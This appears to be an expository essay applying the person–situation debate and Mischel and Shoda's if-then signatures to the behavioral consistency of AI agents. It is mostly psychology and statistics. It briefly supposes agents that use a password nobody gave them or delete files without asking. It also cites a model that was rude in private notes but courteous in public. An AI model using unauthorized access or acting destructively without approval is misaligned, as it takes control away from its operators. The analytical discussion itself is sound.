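# Traits, Situations and If-Then Behavioral Signatures in the Character of AI Agents

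## The dispute over traits and situations, and its bearing on AI agents

In the person–situation debate, personality psychologists have long disagreed about whether lasting traits, such as conscientiousness or aggressiveness, explain and predict a person's conduct better than the circumstances in which the person acts. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later proposed an alternative, that each person's behavior varies from one kind of situation to another in a stable pattern. The same question now arises for AI agents, systems in which a language model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a file system or a web browser.

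Suppose a company runs two such agents, A and B, to maintain its code. Over a month, they ask a person for permission equally often. Agent A asks before it deletes files, but logs in without asking when it finds a password nobody gave it. Agent B deletes files without asking, but asks before it uses such a password. Counting their requests would not distinguish them, but a company with no backups would be unwise to run B, and one that leaves passwords in its code should be wary of A. Do the two agents have the same character?

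Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, describes two people who are equally aggressive on average. One is aggressive towards people he has power over and friendly to people who have power over him, while the other does the reverse. Mischel argues that if these patterns hold up under repeated observation, we can't dismiss them as chance, and they give clues to each person's motives that are lost in the average.

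Real agents stop for various reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) breaks down why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped in a sample of 500,000 stretches of work. Of these stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to get a missing password or other access, and 11% to seek approval for an action. These shares are rough because Claude sorted the reasons. The agent also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its behavior therefore varies with circumstances, but any sensible agent would ask more as the work got harder, so the figure does not yet describe anything distinctive about Claude Code.

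### Terms

A trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, and individuals differ in it. A trait score is one number for an individual's average level of a behavior over many situations. Believers in traits accept that people act differently in different situations. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, part of David Funder's textbook on personality, uses talkativeness as an example. Nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but whoever talks most at the party will probably talk most in the queue too.

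A situation is everything outside an individual that affects what it does at a given moment. For an AI agent, this includes the user's request, the files it finds and the error messages it gets back. Situations are of the same kind when they share a feature that the individual responds to, such as criticism or a missing permission.

Behavior is what an individual observably does, which for an agent means its actions through tools and its messages to people. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, adopt Funder's principle that behavior gets its psychological meaning from the person and the situation together. An agent's request for permission, for example, may reflect caution or only an instruction to ask. Self-report is what an individual says about itself, usually in a questionnaire. Psychologists distinguish it from behavior because people misjudge and flatter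 themselves, and a language model that rates itself "very careful" has not yet shown that it acts carefully.

A model here is a trained language model without the software around it. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory and runs it step by step. An agent is a model and harness together, and a run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Developers use similar terms. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and treats any evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the harness and model working together. In a post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic counts the tools separately from the harness and adds the environment, meaning the product the agent runs in and the files and systems it can reach. All of these shape what an agent does, and attackers can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness.

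### Three answers from psychology

The trait view, the oldest, holds that people have broad dispositions, so a child who is more conscientious than others in class should also be more conscientious at home and on the playing field. Gordon Allport, who launched the field with a book in 1937, held a subtler form of this view, in which a single disposition can lead to quite different acts. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May had already tested the simpler form on schoolchildren in 1928, and the low consistency that they and their successors found troubled psychologists for decades.

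Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* argued that conduct varies too much between situations for broad traits to characterize people well. Social psychologists such as Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett defended what became known as situationism, the view that trait measurements predict little, that circumstances predict more, and that people are mostly mistaken when they explain one another's conduct by personality. Seymour Epstein gave the best-known defense of the trait view in 1979, replying that single acts vary with the moment, but a person's average behavior over many situations is stable, and a trait describes that average.

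Mischel, who did not end up a situationist, later complained that most personality psychologists had read his book as an assault on their field, and he considered it futile to argue over whether person or situation explains more of the variance. He gave his own answer in 1994 and 1995, when he, Shoda and their colleagues published observations from a children's summer camp and a theory to explain them. They held that a person's behavior, measured against what is normal in each kind of situation, varies across situations in a pattern that recurs. This pattern is the if-then signature: *if* other children approach him to play, *then* this boy turns aggressive; *if* an adult scolds him, *then* he is calmer than most. Mischel treats the person's average level of a behavior and the shape of the pattern as two real forms of consistency, and argues that a theory of personality should explain both.

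William Fleeson offered a reconciliation from the trait side in 2001. A trait, on his proposal, is a distribution of momentary states around a stable level, so a person can be talkative on the whole and silent for much of the day. *Personas Are Not People* draws on this idea and on an older statistical tradition to write behavior in one line, and the line is a handy way to see what the parties disagree about. In the notation of *Personas Are Not People* (2026),

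$$Y = \tau + s(X) + \varepsilon$$

where $Y$ is the behavior, $\tau$ the individual's stable level, $s(X)$ the response to the situation $X$, and $\varepsilon$ noise. The paper goes on to extend $s(X)$ with a term specific to the person and the context. Trait psychologists look for the useful information in $\tau$. Situationists look for it in the part of $s(X)$ that everyone shares, and Mischel and Shoda add the part that belongs to the individual.

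### Why the question arises for agents

Developers describe their models in trait words. Anthropic introduced "character training" with Claude 3 in 2024 to encourage traits like curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, describes their default conversational style as warm, empathetic and helpful. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) begins with a vision for Claude's character. A LessWrong forum post, *Listing the Virtues from Claude's Constitution*, describes the document as strikingly close to virtue ethics, the tradition that starts from good character rather than rules or outcomes.

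Words like these are predictions about situations that nobody has tried yet, and developers have limited means of making them come true. Pillay (2026) writes in *Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities* that companies can set limits on a character but cannot prescribe its conduct in every scenario. One of Pillay's examples comes from the AI Village, an experiment in which several models take on weekly challenges. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro called two of its competitors "smug bastards" in its private log and congratulated them in the public chat. A politeness score would average the two, while an if-then description would record rudeness in private notes and courtesy in public, although one episode cannot show that the pattern recurs.

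Evaluators can test only a small selection of settings. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's public test of whether its models follow the Model Spec. The test uses 596 short text conversations to cover 225 clauses, an average of fewer than three per clause. The older GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that the prompts are simple everyday ones, that the test omits agentic settings (which OpenAI tests internally by other means), and that the overall percentages don't account for how often each case comes up in real use. They advise readers to compare models section by section instead of by a single overall score.

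Users then put the models to work in other settings. Anthropic sampled tool calls from its public API, the interface through which other companies' software reaches its models. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, and the rest was spread thinly over customer service, sales, finance and other fields. The companies using the API also write their own instructions, as Anthropic expects them to. A few hard constraints on Claude stay fixed regardless of instructions, but many other behaviors are defaults that businesses and users can switch on or off.

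A test in one setting supports a forecast for another only if some pattern in the agent's behavior holds in both. On the trait view, an agent's standing relative to other agents holds across settings, so a broad enough test is sufficient for most purposes. If agents are more like the children at Mischel and Shoda's camp, results carry over only to the kinds of situation that the test included. The owner of an agent that was never tested with a stray password would then have no evidence of what it does when it finds one.

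### Models and people as objects of measurement

A psychologist cannot put the same person into the same situation twice, because the second time the person remembers the first. A model keeps no memory from one run to the next unless the harness supplies it, so a tester can start it thousands of times from identical conditions, though its behavior will still vary. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time ($0.75^3$). The same arithmetic applies to whether an agent asks permission. One run is therefore weak evidence, but with many identical runs a tester can measure how much of the variation is noise, which is very hard to do with people.

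Researchers also have better records of agents than of people. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, point out that recordings of human behavior are sparse and that people change their behavior when watched, whereas agents leave long, complete logs that a researcher can replay. They collected 345,667 such logs from runs that other groups had already published, far more than a study of children at a camp could produce.

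An agent's harness, which includes its instructions, tools and memory, has no counterpart in a person. A tester can keep the model and change any of these to learn which of them a behavior depends on, but being able to change them also makes it less clear what counts as the individual. Zhao and colleagues want to measure the traits of models, so they estimate the average effect of each harness and subtract it. A company about to give an agent access to its files wants that effect left in, because any deletion would be the work of the model and harness together. A claim about "character" is hard to test unless it specifies whether the individual is the model, with the harness as part of its circumstances, or the agent, which includes the harness.

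People are much easier to study than models in one respect, because there are many more of them. Zhao and colleagues had 80 models. With 80 individuals and two unrelated measures, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than 0.22, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. With ten individuals, the threshold is 0.63. Models are also related to one another. Pillay reports that several Chinese models were trained partly on Claude's outputs, and that Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 told several users who asked that it was Claude. Counting such models as independent individuals exaggerates the evidence. Signatures have the same problem, because working out what is normal in a situation requires other models for comparison.

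### Prediction and character

The dispute contains two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a trait score or an if-then pattern better predicts what an agent will do. The second is which of them, if either, should be called character.

How well a trait predicts behavior depends on what one wants to predict. Funder's reply to the situationists, in W. W. Norton's textbook, is that someone choosing a roommate or an employee cares about how that person will behave over the long run, and an average is a good guide to that. A company can likewise rely on an average if it gives its agent a broad mix of work similar to the mix in the tests, but the company with no backups needs to know specifically how its agent handles deletion.

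Character seems to require more than predictable behavior. Suppose agent A uses stray passwords because a line in its harness tells it to. The pattern would be stable and would predict A's conduct very well, but it would vanish as soon as somebody removed the line, so few people would call it the character of the model. Conversely, a model that refuses under any pressure to help build weapons of mass casualty seems a clear case of character, yet the refusal is almost no help in predicting how the model will behave on an ordinary working day.

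*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) notes that many moral benchmarks for language models assume stable values or character traits, an assumption that situationist philosophers question in the human case. Situationists cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Their critics either dispute the experiments or revise the notion of a character trait to allow for such sensitivity. The revision is easy to accept for an agent that asks before deleting files, since a possibly permanent loss is a good reason to ask, but much harder to accept for an agent whose requests for permission depend on the color of a folder icon, even if they do so reliably.

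## How consistent people are across situations, and what averaging recovers

### Measuring consistency

Psychologists have studied since the 1920s whether people keep their standing relative to others from one situation to another. Their usual measure is the cross-situational consistency coefficient. To calculate it, a researcher measures a behavior in the same group of people in two situations and correlates the two sets of measurements. The coefficient runs from −1 to +1. If the children who talk most at dinner also talk most in class, it will be close to +1. If talking at dinner doesn't predict talking in class, it will be close to 0, and if the children who talk most at dinner talk least in class, it will be negative.

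The coefficient is unaffected by changes that apply equally to everyone, such as people talking less in a queue than at a party. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) therefore describes consistency as a "relatively invariant rank-ordering of individuals across situations".

Temporal stability is the corresponding figure for the same kind of situation on different occasions, such as dinner this week and dinner next week. A boy who is always the loudest at dinner and always the quietest in class is very stable over time but very inconsistent across situations. In practice the two measures overlap, because different situations also occur at different times and no situation recurs exactly (Diener and Larsen, 1984, *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*).

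Researchers also correlate questionnaires with acts, for example people's ratings of their own sociability with the number of parties they go to. A low correlation here is harder to interpret, because it may mean that people behave inconsistently, that they describe themselves badly, or that the questionnaire covers the wrong things. Accounts of the debate often quote the same ceiling of 0.30 or 0.40 for this correlation and for the correlation between acts in two situations, so it's worth checking which one a given figure describes.

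### The field studies

Hartshorne and May's research on schoolchildren set the pattern for later work. In their 1928 volume on deceit, they judged honesty by whether children cheated when they had the chance, and compared each child's conduct across settings. A child who cheated in one setting was only somewhat more likely than others to cheat in another. Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* reports that Mischel reviewed this research and several other studies for his 1968 book and consistently found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4.

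Theodore Newcomb found even less consistency in a study, published in 1929, of how outgoing or withdrawn 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp. He collected daily records of particular incidents rather than general impressions, with questions such as how much of the time a boy had talked at table and what percentage of the time he had worked or played alone. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14. Mischel writes that the figure shocked Newcomb, who eventually gave up this line of work and became a social psychologist.

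One way to judge a correlation is to ask how often it would lead to a correct guess about whether someone falls in the upper or lower half of a group. Blind guessing is right 50% of the time, and the correlation adds half its value to that. With a correlation of about 0.14, a camp counselor who knew how a boy behaved at meals would correctly guess his behavior in another situation about 57% of the time.

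With only 51 boys, chance alone produces a correlation above 0.28 or below −0.28 about one time in twenty, so a correlation of 0.14 between a single pair of situations would be weak evidence of consistency. The average over all 210 pairs of the 21 situations is much steadier, even though every pair involves the same boys, so it is reasonable to conclude that the boys' consistency was low but above zero.

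Adults had decided which acts counted as honest or outgoing, and the children may have seen no connection between them. Mischel and Philip Peake guarded against this problem in a study of conscientiousness and friendliness at an American college, published in 1982. They asked students there to name the behaviors and settings that bore on each trait, then observed conscientiousness repeatedly over a semester in the classroom, the dormitory and the library. Mischel later summarized the results by saying that a student might be more conscientious than most in some situations and distinctly less so in others. Students' behavior was stable over time within situations of a similar type.

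Mischel and Peake also asked the students how consistent they thought they were. Their answers were strongly related to how stable their behavior was over time, but unrelated to how much it varied between types of situation. This suggests how people might come to believe in broad traits without much evidence for them. Someone who sees a colleague only in meetings, and finds him argumentative every time, could easily mistake that stability over time for consistency across situations.

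### Mischel's argument in 1968

Long before the 1982 study, Mischel had enough evidence to make roughly the following argument in *Personality and Assessment* (1968).

1. If broad traits govern conduct, people should keep much the same rank order on a behavior from one situation to the next, and a trait score should predict what they do.
2. The correlation between behavior in one situation and behavior in another is low, seldom above about 0.30.
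3. The correlation between a questionnaire score and anything measured by other means is also low, usually between 0.20 and 0.30.
4. Correlations between one questionnaire and another are often much higher, but they concern how people describe themselves.
5. Broad traits therefore do not characterize individuals accurately.

*Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009) reprints the passage in which Mischel suggested the name "personality coefficient" for the correlations of 0.20 to 0.30 between questionnaires and other measures. Mischel was describing what researchers persistently found, but later writers treated 0.30 as an upper limit, which Richard Nisbett raised to 0.40 in 1980. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it accounts for, so a trait that correlates with an act at 0.30 accounts for 9% of the variation in that act, and one that correlates at 0.40 accounts for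 16%.

Some defenders of traits argued that different acts can express the same trait, so a person may have consistent traits even when his behavior looks inconsistent. Diener and Larsen cite this argument from 1972, and Allport had held much the same view. It is plausible, but it makes a trait harder to test, because a psychologist who can decide afterwards which acts express the trait can fit it to almost any record of behavior.

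Mischel claimed less than his reputation suggests. The correlations he reported were above zero, and he allowed that people probably are consistent in their intellectual abilities and styles of thinking. He did not deny that behavior is stable over time when circumstances stay the same, and in the 1970s he wrote that this stability appeared to be substantial, while consistency across situations appeared to be small. He also accepted that some people are more sociable or more punctual on average than others.

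As W. W. Norton's textbook reconstructs their reasoning, the situationists also inferred that situations are powerful from the low limit on how well traits predict behavior. But a low correlation for traits does not by itself show this. If a trait accounts for 9% of the variation in a behavior, the remaining 91% includes the effect of the situation, but also chance, measurement error and the particular way each person responds to each situation. Finding out how much situations account for requires measuring their effects on the same scale.

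### How large a correlation of 0.40 is

In 1983, Funder and his colleague Daniel Ozer went back to the original data from famous experiments that social psychologists cited as proof of the power of the situation, and converted the results into correlations. Helping a person in distress correlated at −0.39 with being in a hurry and at −0.38 with the number of bystanders. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority told people to give electric shocks to a victim, obedience correlated at 0.42 with isolating the victim and at 0.36 with having the authority close by. When people were paid to say something they didn't believe, the size of the payment correlated with attitude change at −0.36, meaning that people who were paid less changed their minds more.

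These effects come from classic experiments and are about as large as the supposed ceiling for traits. A later review, cited in W. W. Norton's textbook, put the typical situational effect in social psychology at 0.21, with about two-thirds of effects between 0.06 and 0.36. For comparison, the textbook gives a correlation of −0.34 between a weather station's altitude and its average temperature, a relationship that is common knowledge. If half of a group will succeed and half are predicted to, a correlation of 0.40 makes the prediction correct 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That would be useful to an employer choosing whom to send on an expensive training course.

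Funder adds that correlations of this size are close to the theoretical maximum if behavior has several causes. If *n* equally strong, unrelated causes fully determine an act, each correlates with it at $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.41 for six causes and 0.30 for eleven. Expecting a single trait to correlate with a single act at 0.80 means assuming that other causes matter little.

Funder and Ozer's comparison is a good answer to the claim that situations explain behavior and traits don't. It is less reliable as a measure of how much situations matter in general, because the size of an experimental effect depends on how different the experimenter makes the conditions. Larger differences in payment or in the number of bystanders might have produced larger correlations. Defenders of broad traits also still had to explain why a boy's behavior in one situation at Newcomb's camp was such a poor guide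 to his behavior in the next.

### Averaging over many situations

Epstein argued that mood, circumstances and chance also influence a single act, but tend to cancel out in an average over many occasions. He showed that, for several kinds of behavior and feeling, people's averages became more reliable as he included more occasions.

The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists have used since the early twentieth century, predicts how large the effect should be. Write a person's behavior in situation $j$ as

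$$X_j = T + E_j$$

where $T$ is the person's general level and $E_j$ is everything that moves the behavior above or below that level in this situation. Any effect that the situation has on everybody can be left out, since a correlation ignores it. Choose the units so that the variance of $X_j$ across people is 1. If the deviations in two situations have nothing to do with each other or with $T$, then $T$ is all that two acts by the same person have in common, and the correlation between them, $r$, equals the variance of $T$. The deviations have the remaining variance, $1 - r$.

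An average over $k$ situations still contains the whole of $T$, but the deviations partly cancel and their variance falls to $(1 - r)/k$. Now take two such averages for each person, over two separate sets of situations. The correlation between them is the share of an average's variance that comes from $T$:

$$r_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With Newcomb's $r = 0.14$, the expected correlation between the two averages is $1.4 / 2.26$, or 0.62, if each covers ten situations, and $2.8 / 3.66$, or 0.77, if each covers twenty. So if Newcomb had observed his boys in 40 situations, split these randomly in half and averaged each half, the boys' order in one half would have predicted their order in the other well.

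It would still have predicted a boy's individual acts poorly. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between a person's average over $k$ situations and a single act in a new one is $\sqrt{r \times r_k}$. For $r = 0.14$, the two correlations compare as follows.

| Situations in each average | Average with another average | Average with a single new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
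| 10 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Averaging does not make the acts less variable. Two single acts by the same boy still correlate at 0.14, however many others Newcomb records. An average over many acts predicts a single act better than another single act does, because it measures $T$ more accurately. But $T$ accounts for only 14% of the variance in the act, so no amount of observation can lift the correlation above $\sqrt{0.14}$, or 0.37. There would therefore appear to be a ceiling of just under 0.40 even if people carried the trait into every situation and a psychologist measured it without error. Epstein's high correlations and Mischel's low ones can thus come from the same set of observations.

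For the same reason, a high correlation between averages is weak evidence of a strong trait. Mischel and Shoda observe that as long as single correlations are above zero on average, averaging over enough situations can make the correlation between averages very high. Even if single situations correlate at only $r = 0.05$, averages over 100 situations would correlate at 0.84. Diener and Larsen conclude that one cannot compare correlations from different studies without knowing how many occasions went into each.

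The number of occasions behind a measurement isn't always obvious. One early study of punctuality recorded single acts in various settings and found little consistency. But a study of delinquents that used independent raters found correlations of 0.42 for apathetic behavior and 0.52 for angry or defiant behavior. Diener and Larsen suggest that raters produce higher correlations because they mentally average many occasions in each judgment.

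### A trait as a distribution of moments

Fleeson describes a person's traits as distributions of momentary states. In a typical study, participants carry a small device for a few weeks. Several times a day, they rate how outgoing, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and intellectually engaged their current behavior is on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings give each participant a distribution on each trait. Its center is the participant's average, and its spread is how much their behavior varies around that average.

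Fleeson found that a typical person's behavior varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages varied from one person to another. It also varied about as much as the person's emotions, which most of us think of as passing states. But people's averages were very stable, with correlations of around 0.9 from one week to another.

*How Stable, Really?*, a review of research on fluctuations in personality, describes later studies by Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher with similar results. Fleeson and Gallagher concluded that the typical person regularly shows most levels of most of the behaviors they measured, and varies especially widely in extraversion and conscientiousness. People's scores on ordinary trait questionnaires predicted their average behavior.

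These figures fit the Spearman–Brown formula closely. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, a study of momentary personality, reports that in earlier research differences between people accounted for 18% to 33% of the variance in moment-to-moment ratings. That share is also the expected correlation between two ratings of the same person at random moments, so it can serve as $r$. With five ratings a day, or 35 a week, the formula gives a correlation of 0.88 to 0.95 between one week's average and the next, which is about what Fleeson found. Predicting a single rating from the person's average would, at best, give a correlation of only 0.42 to 0.57.

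These shares are larger than Newcomb's 0.14. This may be partly because Fleeson's participants rated themselves, whereas Newcomb relied on records of incidents. Another likely reason is that ordinary weeks resemble one another. A teacher faces the same class this week and next, so her two weekly averages contain the same situations in similar proportions. If she is unusually outgoing in class and nowhere else, this will raise both averages, and in the formula it will count as part of her general level. A correlation of 0.9 between weeks is therefore excellent evidence that people's average behavior is stable in the lives they lead, but weaker evidence that they would rank in the same order if their circumstances changed.

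How much a person varies seems to be a fairly stable characteristic, though less stable than the person's average. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* compares people's averages and variability from one week to the next. For neurotic, extraverted and open experiences, the averages correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 and the variability at 0.67 to 0.82. The same study found that differences between people accounted for 54% to 67% of the variance in what they experienced, but only 31% to 55% of the variance in how they behaved, so in this sample behavior changed more than feelings did.

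A distribution shows how often someone is outgoing, but not when or why. Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme therefore added an explanation to the account in 2015 and called the result whole trait theory. In this theory, a trait is the distribution together with the processes that produce it, such as the person's goals and interpretations of events. If two people at a party are equally talkative in general, the one who wants to make friends there will talk more. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, which applies the theory to virtues, reports wide support for the finding that averages of momentary ratings agree closely with trait questionnaires, but also a continuing debate about what the averages capture. Participants usually provide both the ratings and the questionnaire answers, so some of the agreement may reflect a settled view of themselves.

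Fleeson thinks both sides of the person–situation debate were partly right, situationists about what people do from moment to moment and trait psychologists about long-run averages. This explains the correlations convincingly, but it does not distinguish chance variation around a person's average from regular responses to particular situations. The correlations so far cannot show how much of the variation is due to each. To separate the two, a researcher has to observe the same people many times in each of several situations.

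### Forty-two students on 3,512 occasions

Diener and Larsen collected data of this kind from 42 students at the University of Illinois. For six weeks the students wore watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day. Each time, they rated their feelings on 41 scales and noted what they were doing, which produced 3,512 reports, or about 84 per student. Diener and Larsen compared very different situations: being in conversation with being alone, work with recreation, and novel situations with typical ones. The average number of reports per student ranged from 19 to 57 across these situations.

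They calculated each student's average rating in each situation and correlated the averages. Even an average over 20 or 30 reports contains some error, so they estimated the error by comparing odd days with even days and corrected the correlations for it. Finally, they worked backwards to estimate what the correlations between single occasions would have been. The table shows the corrected figures for five of the responses, and the final columns show stability from the first three weeks to the last three.

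| Response | In conversation and alone: averages | Single occasions | Work and recreation: averages | Single occasions | First and last three weeks: averages | Single occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with life | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Positive feelings | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Productive | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Physically active | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
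| Sociable | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The results for positive feelings are what Epstein would expect. A student's happiness on one occasion barely predicts their happiness on another occasion in a different situation, but students who are happier than others on average when alone also tend to be happier on average in company. Life satisfaction was the only response in the study that was substantially consistent from one single occasion to another. This is not very surprising, since people rating their satisfaction with life are judging more than the present moment.

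The lower rows are harder to reconcile with the idea that inconsistency is mostly noise. Averaging many occasions within one situation cancels out chance influences, but not the person's particular response to that situation, because it is there every time. If chance were the only reason for low consistency, the correlations between these averages, corrected for the remaining error, would all be close to 1. The corrected correlation between physical activity in company and alone is 0.15, so the most active students in company were evidently not the most active when alone. Yet the same students' physical activity correlated at 0.76 between novel and typical situations, so how consistent activity is depends on which situations are compared.

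With only 42 students, the individual correlations in the table are imprecise. Those below about 0.30 could plausibly be due to chance, and the differences among correlations from 0.13 to 0.40 are not worth interpreting. The gap between life satisfaction and sociability is far too large to be due to chance.

Defenders of traits had also replied to Mischel that some people are more consistent than others, and Diener and Larsen tested this claim. They measured how much each student's averages changed between one pair of situations, then checked whether students who changed little there also changed little between another pair. Across twelve responses, the correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.68. This supports the claim, although Diener and Larsen warn that measures of change contain extra error and that these figures are only a rough guide.

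Diener and Larsen also found that the responses that were most stable over time tended to be the most consistent across situations, with a correlation of 0.81 over 32 scales. Mischel had argued that people behave the same way in a recurring situation because it keeps rewarding the same behavior, and differently in different situations because they notice that the rewards differ. Diener and Larsen reply that if the environment alone explained behavior, there would be no reason for stability and consistency to be correlated. They think some responses probably depend more on the person than others do. However, the choice of scales may explain some of the correlation. "Satisfied with my life" is a general judgment, which will change less across times and situations than a momentary feeling such as "energetic".

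All of these figures come from the students' own reports. Diener and Larsen checked whether habits in using the scales, such as favoring high numbers, had made the students look more consistent than they were. Adjusting for such habits lowered the stability of positive feelings only from 0.79 to 0.76, before the correction for error. But even the behavioral items are ratings of how active or productive a student felt, and an observer timing the students' activities might have obtained different results.

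### What averaging discards

Mischel objects that some psychologists treat averages as the whole of personality. He and Shoda illustrate the objection with an example from meteorology. It is useful to know that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would give up on forecasting the weather more accurately and would learn little about the atmospheric processes that change it.

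Averaging removes chance variation, as intended, but it also removes the spread in a person's behavior, so someone who is always moderately talkative gets the same score as someone who alternates between silence and monologue. It also removes each person's particular response to each kind of situation, which in Diener and Larsen's data was large enough to reorder the students almost completely on some responses. In the Spearman–Brown derivation, all of this is part of the term $E$, and the formula works equally well whether $E$ is pure accident or contains regular responses to particular situations.

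The same holds for tests of AI agents. If a tester spreads a thousand runs over a hundred situations and reports one average, that average may predict the agent's average over another hundred situations of the same mix, but it still would not distinguish agent A from agent B.

Mischel and Shoda wanted to find out whether any of the variation that averaging discards recurs as an if-then signature. They needed separate records of each child's behavior in each situation, with enough observations per situation to compare one sample of that behavior with another.

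## If-then signatures: definition and evidence in people

### Computing a signature

An if-then signature must be distinctive and stable. If a boy shouts more when other children tease him than when an adult praises him, that alone is not a signature, because most children do the same. Shouting at a counselor who praises him is more unusual, but it is part of a signature only if he tends to do it repeatedly.

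Mischel and Shoda describe a calculation that checks for both distinctiveness and stability. Observers first record how often a child behaves in a certain way in each kind of situation, for example on what share of the occasions when an adult warned him he answered with verbal aggression. The researcher then standardizes each rate against the other children's rates in the same situation:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij} - m_j}{s_j}$$

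Here $x_{ij}$ is child $i$'s rate in situation $j$, $m_j$ is the average rate of all the children in that situation, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the children differ there. A score of 0 is average for the situation, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above average. A child's scores across all the situations make up a profile. The researcher computes this profile twice, from two sets of occasions that don't overlap, and the correlation between the two versions is the child's profile stability. It is calculated across situations within one child, unlike a cross-situational consistency coefficient, which is calculated across children.

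The following invented figures show the percentage of occasions on which a boy was verbally aggressive, with his standardized scores in brackets. For simplicity, the group's averages are the same in both samples.

| Situation | All children: average | Standard deviation | Boy, first sample | Boy, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer teases | 40% | 20 | 40% (0.0) | 50% (0.5) |
| Adult warns | 15% | 10 | 35% (2.0) | 30% (1.5) |
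| Adult gives time out | 20% | 10 | 30% (1.0) | 35% (1.5) |
| Peer approaches to play | 10% | 5 | 5% (−1.0) | 10% (0.0) |
| Adult praises | 4% | 4 | 4% (0.0) | 2% (−0.5) |

In both samples the boy is aggressive most often when another child teases him, but so is the average child, and his scores for teasing are close to 0. He stands out when adults warn or punish him. His scores in the two samples correlate at 0.81, so his profile is fairly stable. If the researcher had correlated the raw percentages instead, nearly every child would have looked stable, because nearly every child is aggressive more often when teased than when praised.

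### Why the trait view predicts a stability of zero

On the simplest trait view, an aggressive child is more aggressive than others by about the same amount everywhere. The child's score in each situation is then a constant plus chance:

$$z_{ij} = T_i + e_{ij}$$

Adding the same amount to every number in one list does not change a correlation, so $T_i$ does not affect the profile stability. Only the chance part is left, and chance in one set of occasions is independent of chance in another. Some children would have positive stabilities and others negative ones, and the average over many children would be zero. If the average is reliably above zero, some of the variation that a trait score treats as noise must recur.

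Profile stability therefore differs from everyday consistency. A girl who is always exactly one standard deviation more talkative than her classmates would show a trait perfectly, but her profile would be flat, and a flat profile has no defined correlation with any other. With a little noise, her stability would vary around zero. Mischel and Shoda note that the more a person's behavior follows a stable pattern across situations, the less cross-situational consistency one can expect.

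The prediction of exactly zero holds only if the trait affects behavior equally strongly in every situation. If a hot temper shows more under teasing than under praise, hot-tempered children's profiles will tend to peak at teasing and placid children's will tend to dip there, in both samples. A single broad trait would then produce slightly stable profiles on its own. But if the trait correlates with behavior at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in five situations, behavior in different situations would correlate at about 0.16 on average, close to what Newcomb found, and the average profile stability would be only about 0.03, so a much larger figure would need another explanation.

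### The camp study

Like Newcomb, Mischel and Shoda collected their data at a summer camp, but they had video cameras and computers. Mischel later explained that the camp was also a treatment program for children with behavior problems, particularly with aggression and self-control. The children were 7 to 13 years old and stayed for six weeks. Trained observers unobtrusively watched each child for an average of 167 hours, about four hours a day.

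Earlier researchers had mostly compared places and activities, such as the dining hall and the playground. Mischel and Shoda wanted situations that could arise in any of these places. They chose them partly by listening to how children and staff at the camp described one another. Three situations were negative: a peer teased, provoked or threatened the child; an adult warned the child; or an adult gave the child time out, a period of exclusion from the group's activity. In the two positive situations, a peer approached the child in a friendly way or an adult praised the child.

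As in Newcomb's study, the children's rank order on aggression changed a good deal between situations. A child's aggression when teased by other children was a poor predictor of his aggression when warned by an adult.

The profiles, which Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright published in 1994, were the new result. Mischel and Shoda illustrate them with the verbal aggression of two children. Child 9, whose profile stability was 0.89, was more than two standard deviations above normal when an adult warned him, but below normal when another child approached him in a friendly way. Child 28, whose profile stability was 0.49, was most aggressive, compared with other children, when a peer made a friendly approach, and was not particularly aggressive after a warning. A counselor who knew only that both boys could be verbally aggressive could not predict which situations were likely to provoke each of them.

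The next table gives the average stability over all the children, first across the five situations and then across the three negative ones alone.

| Behavior | Five situations | Three negative situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Physical aggression | not computed | 0.32 |
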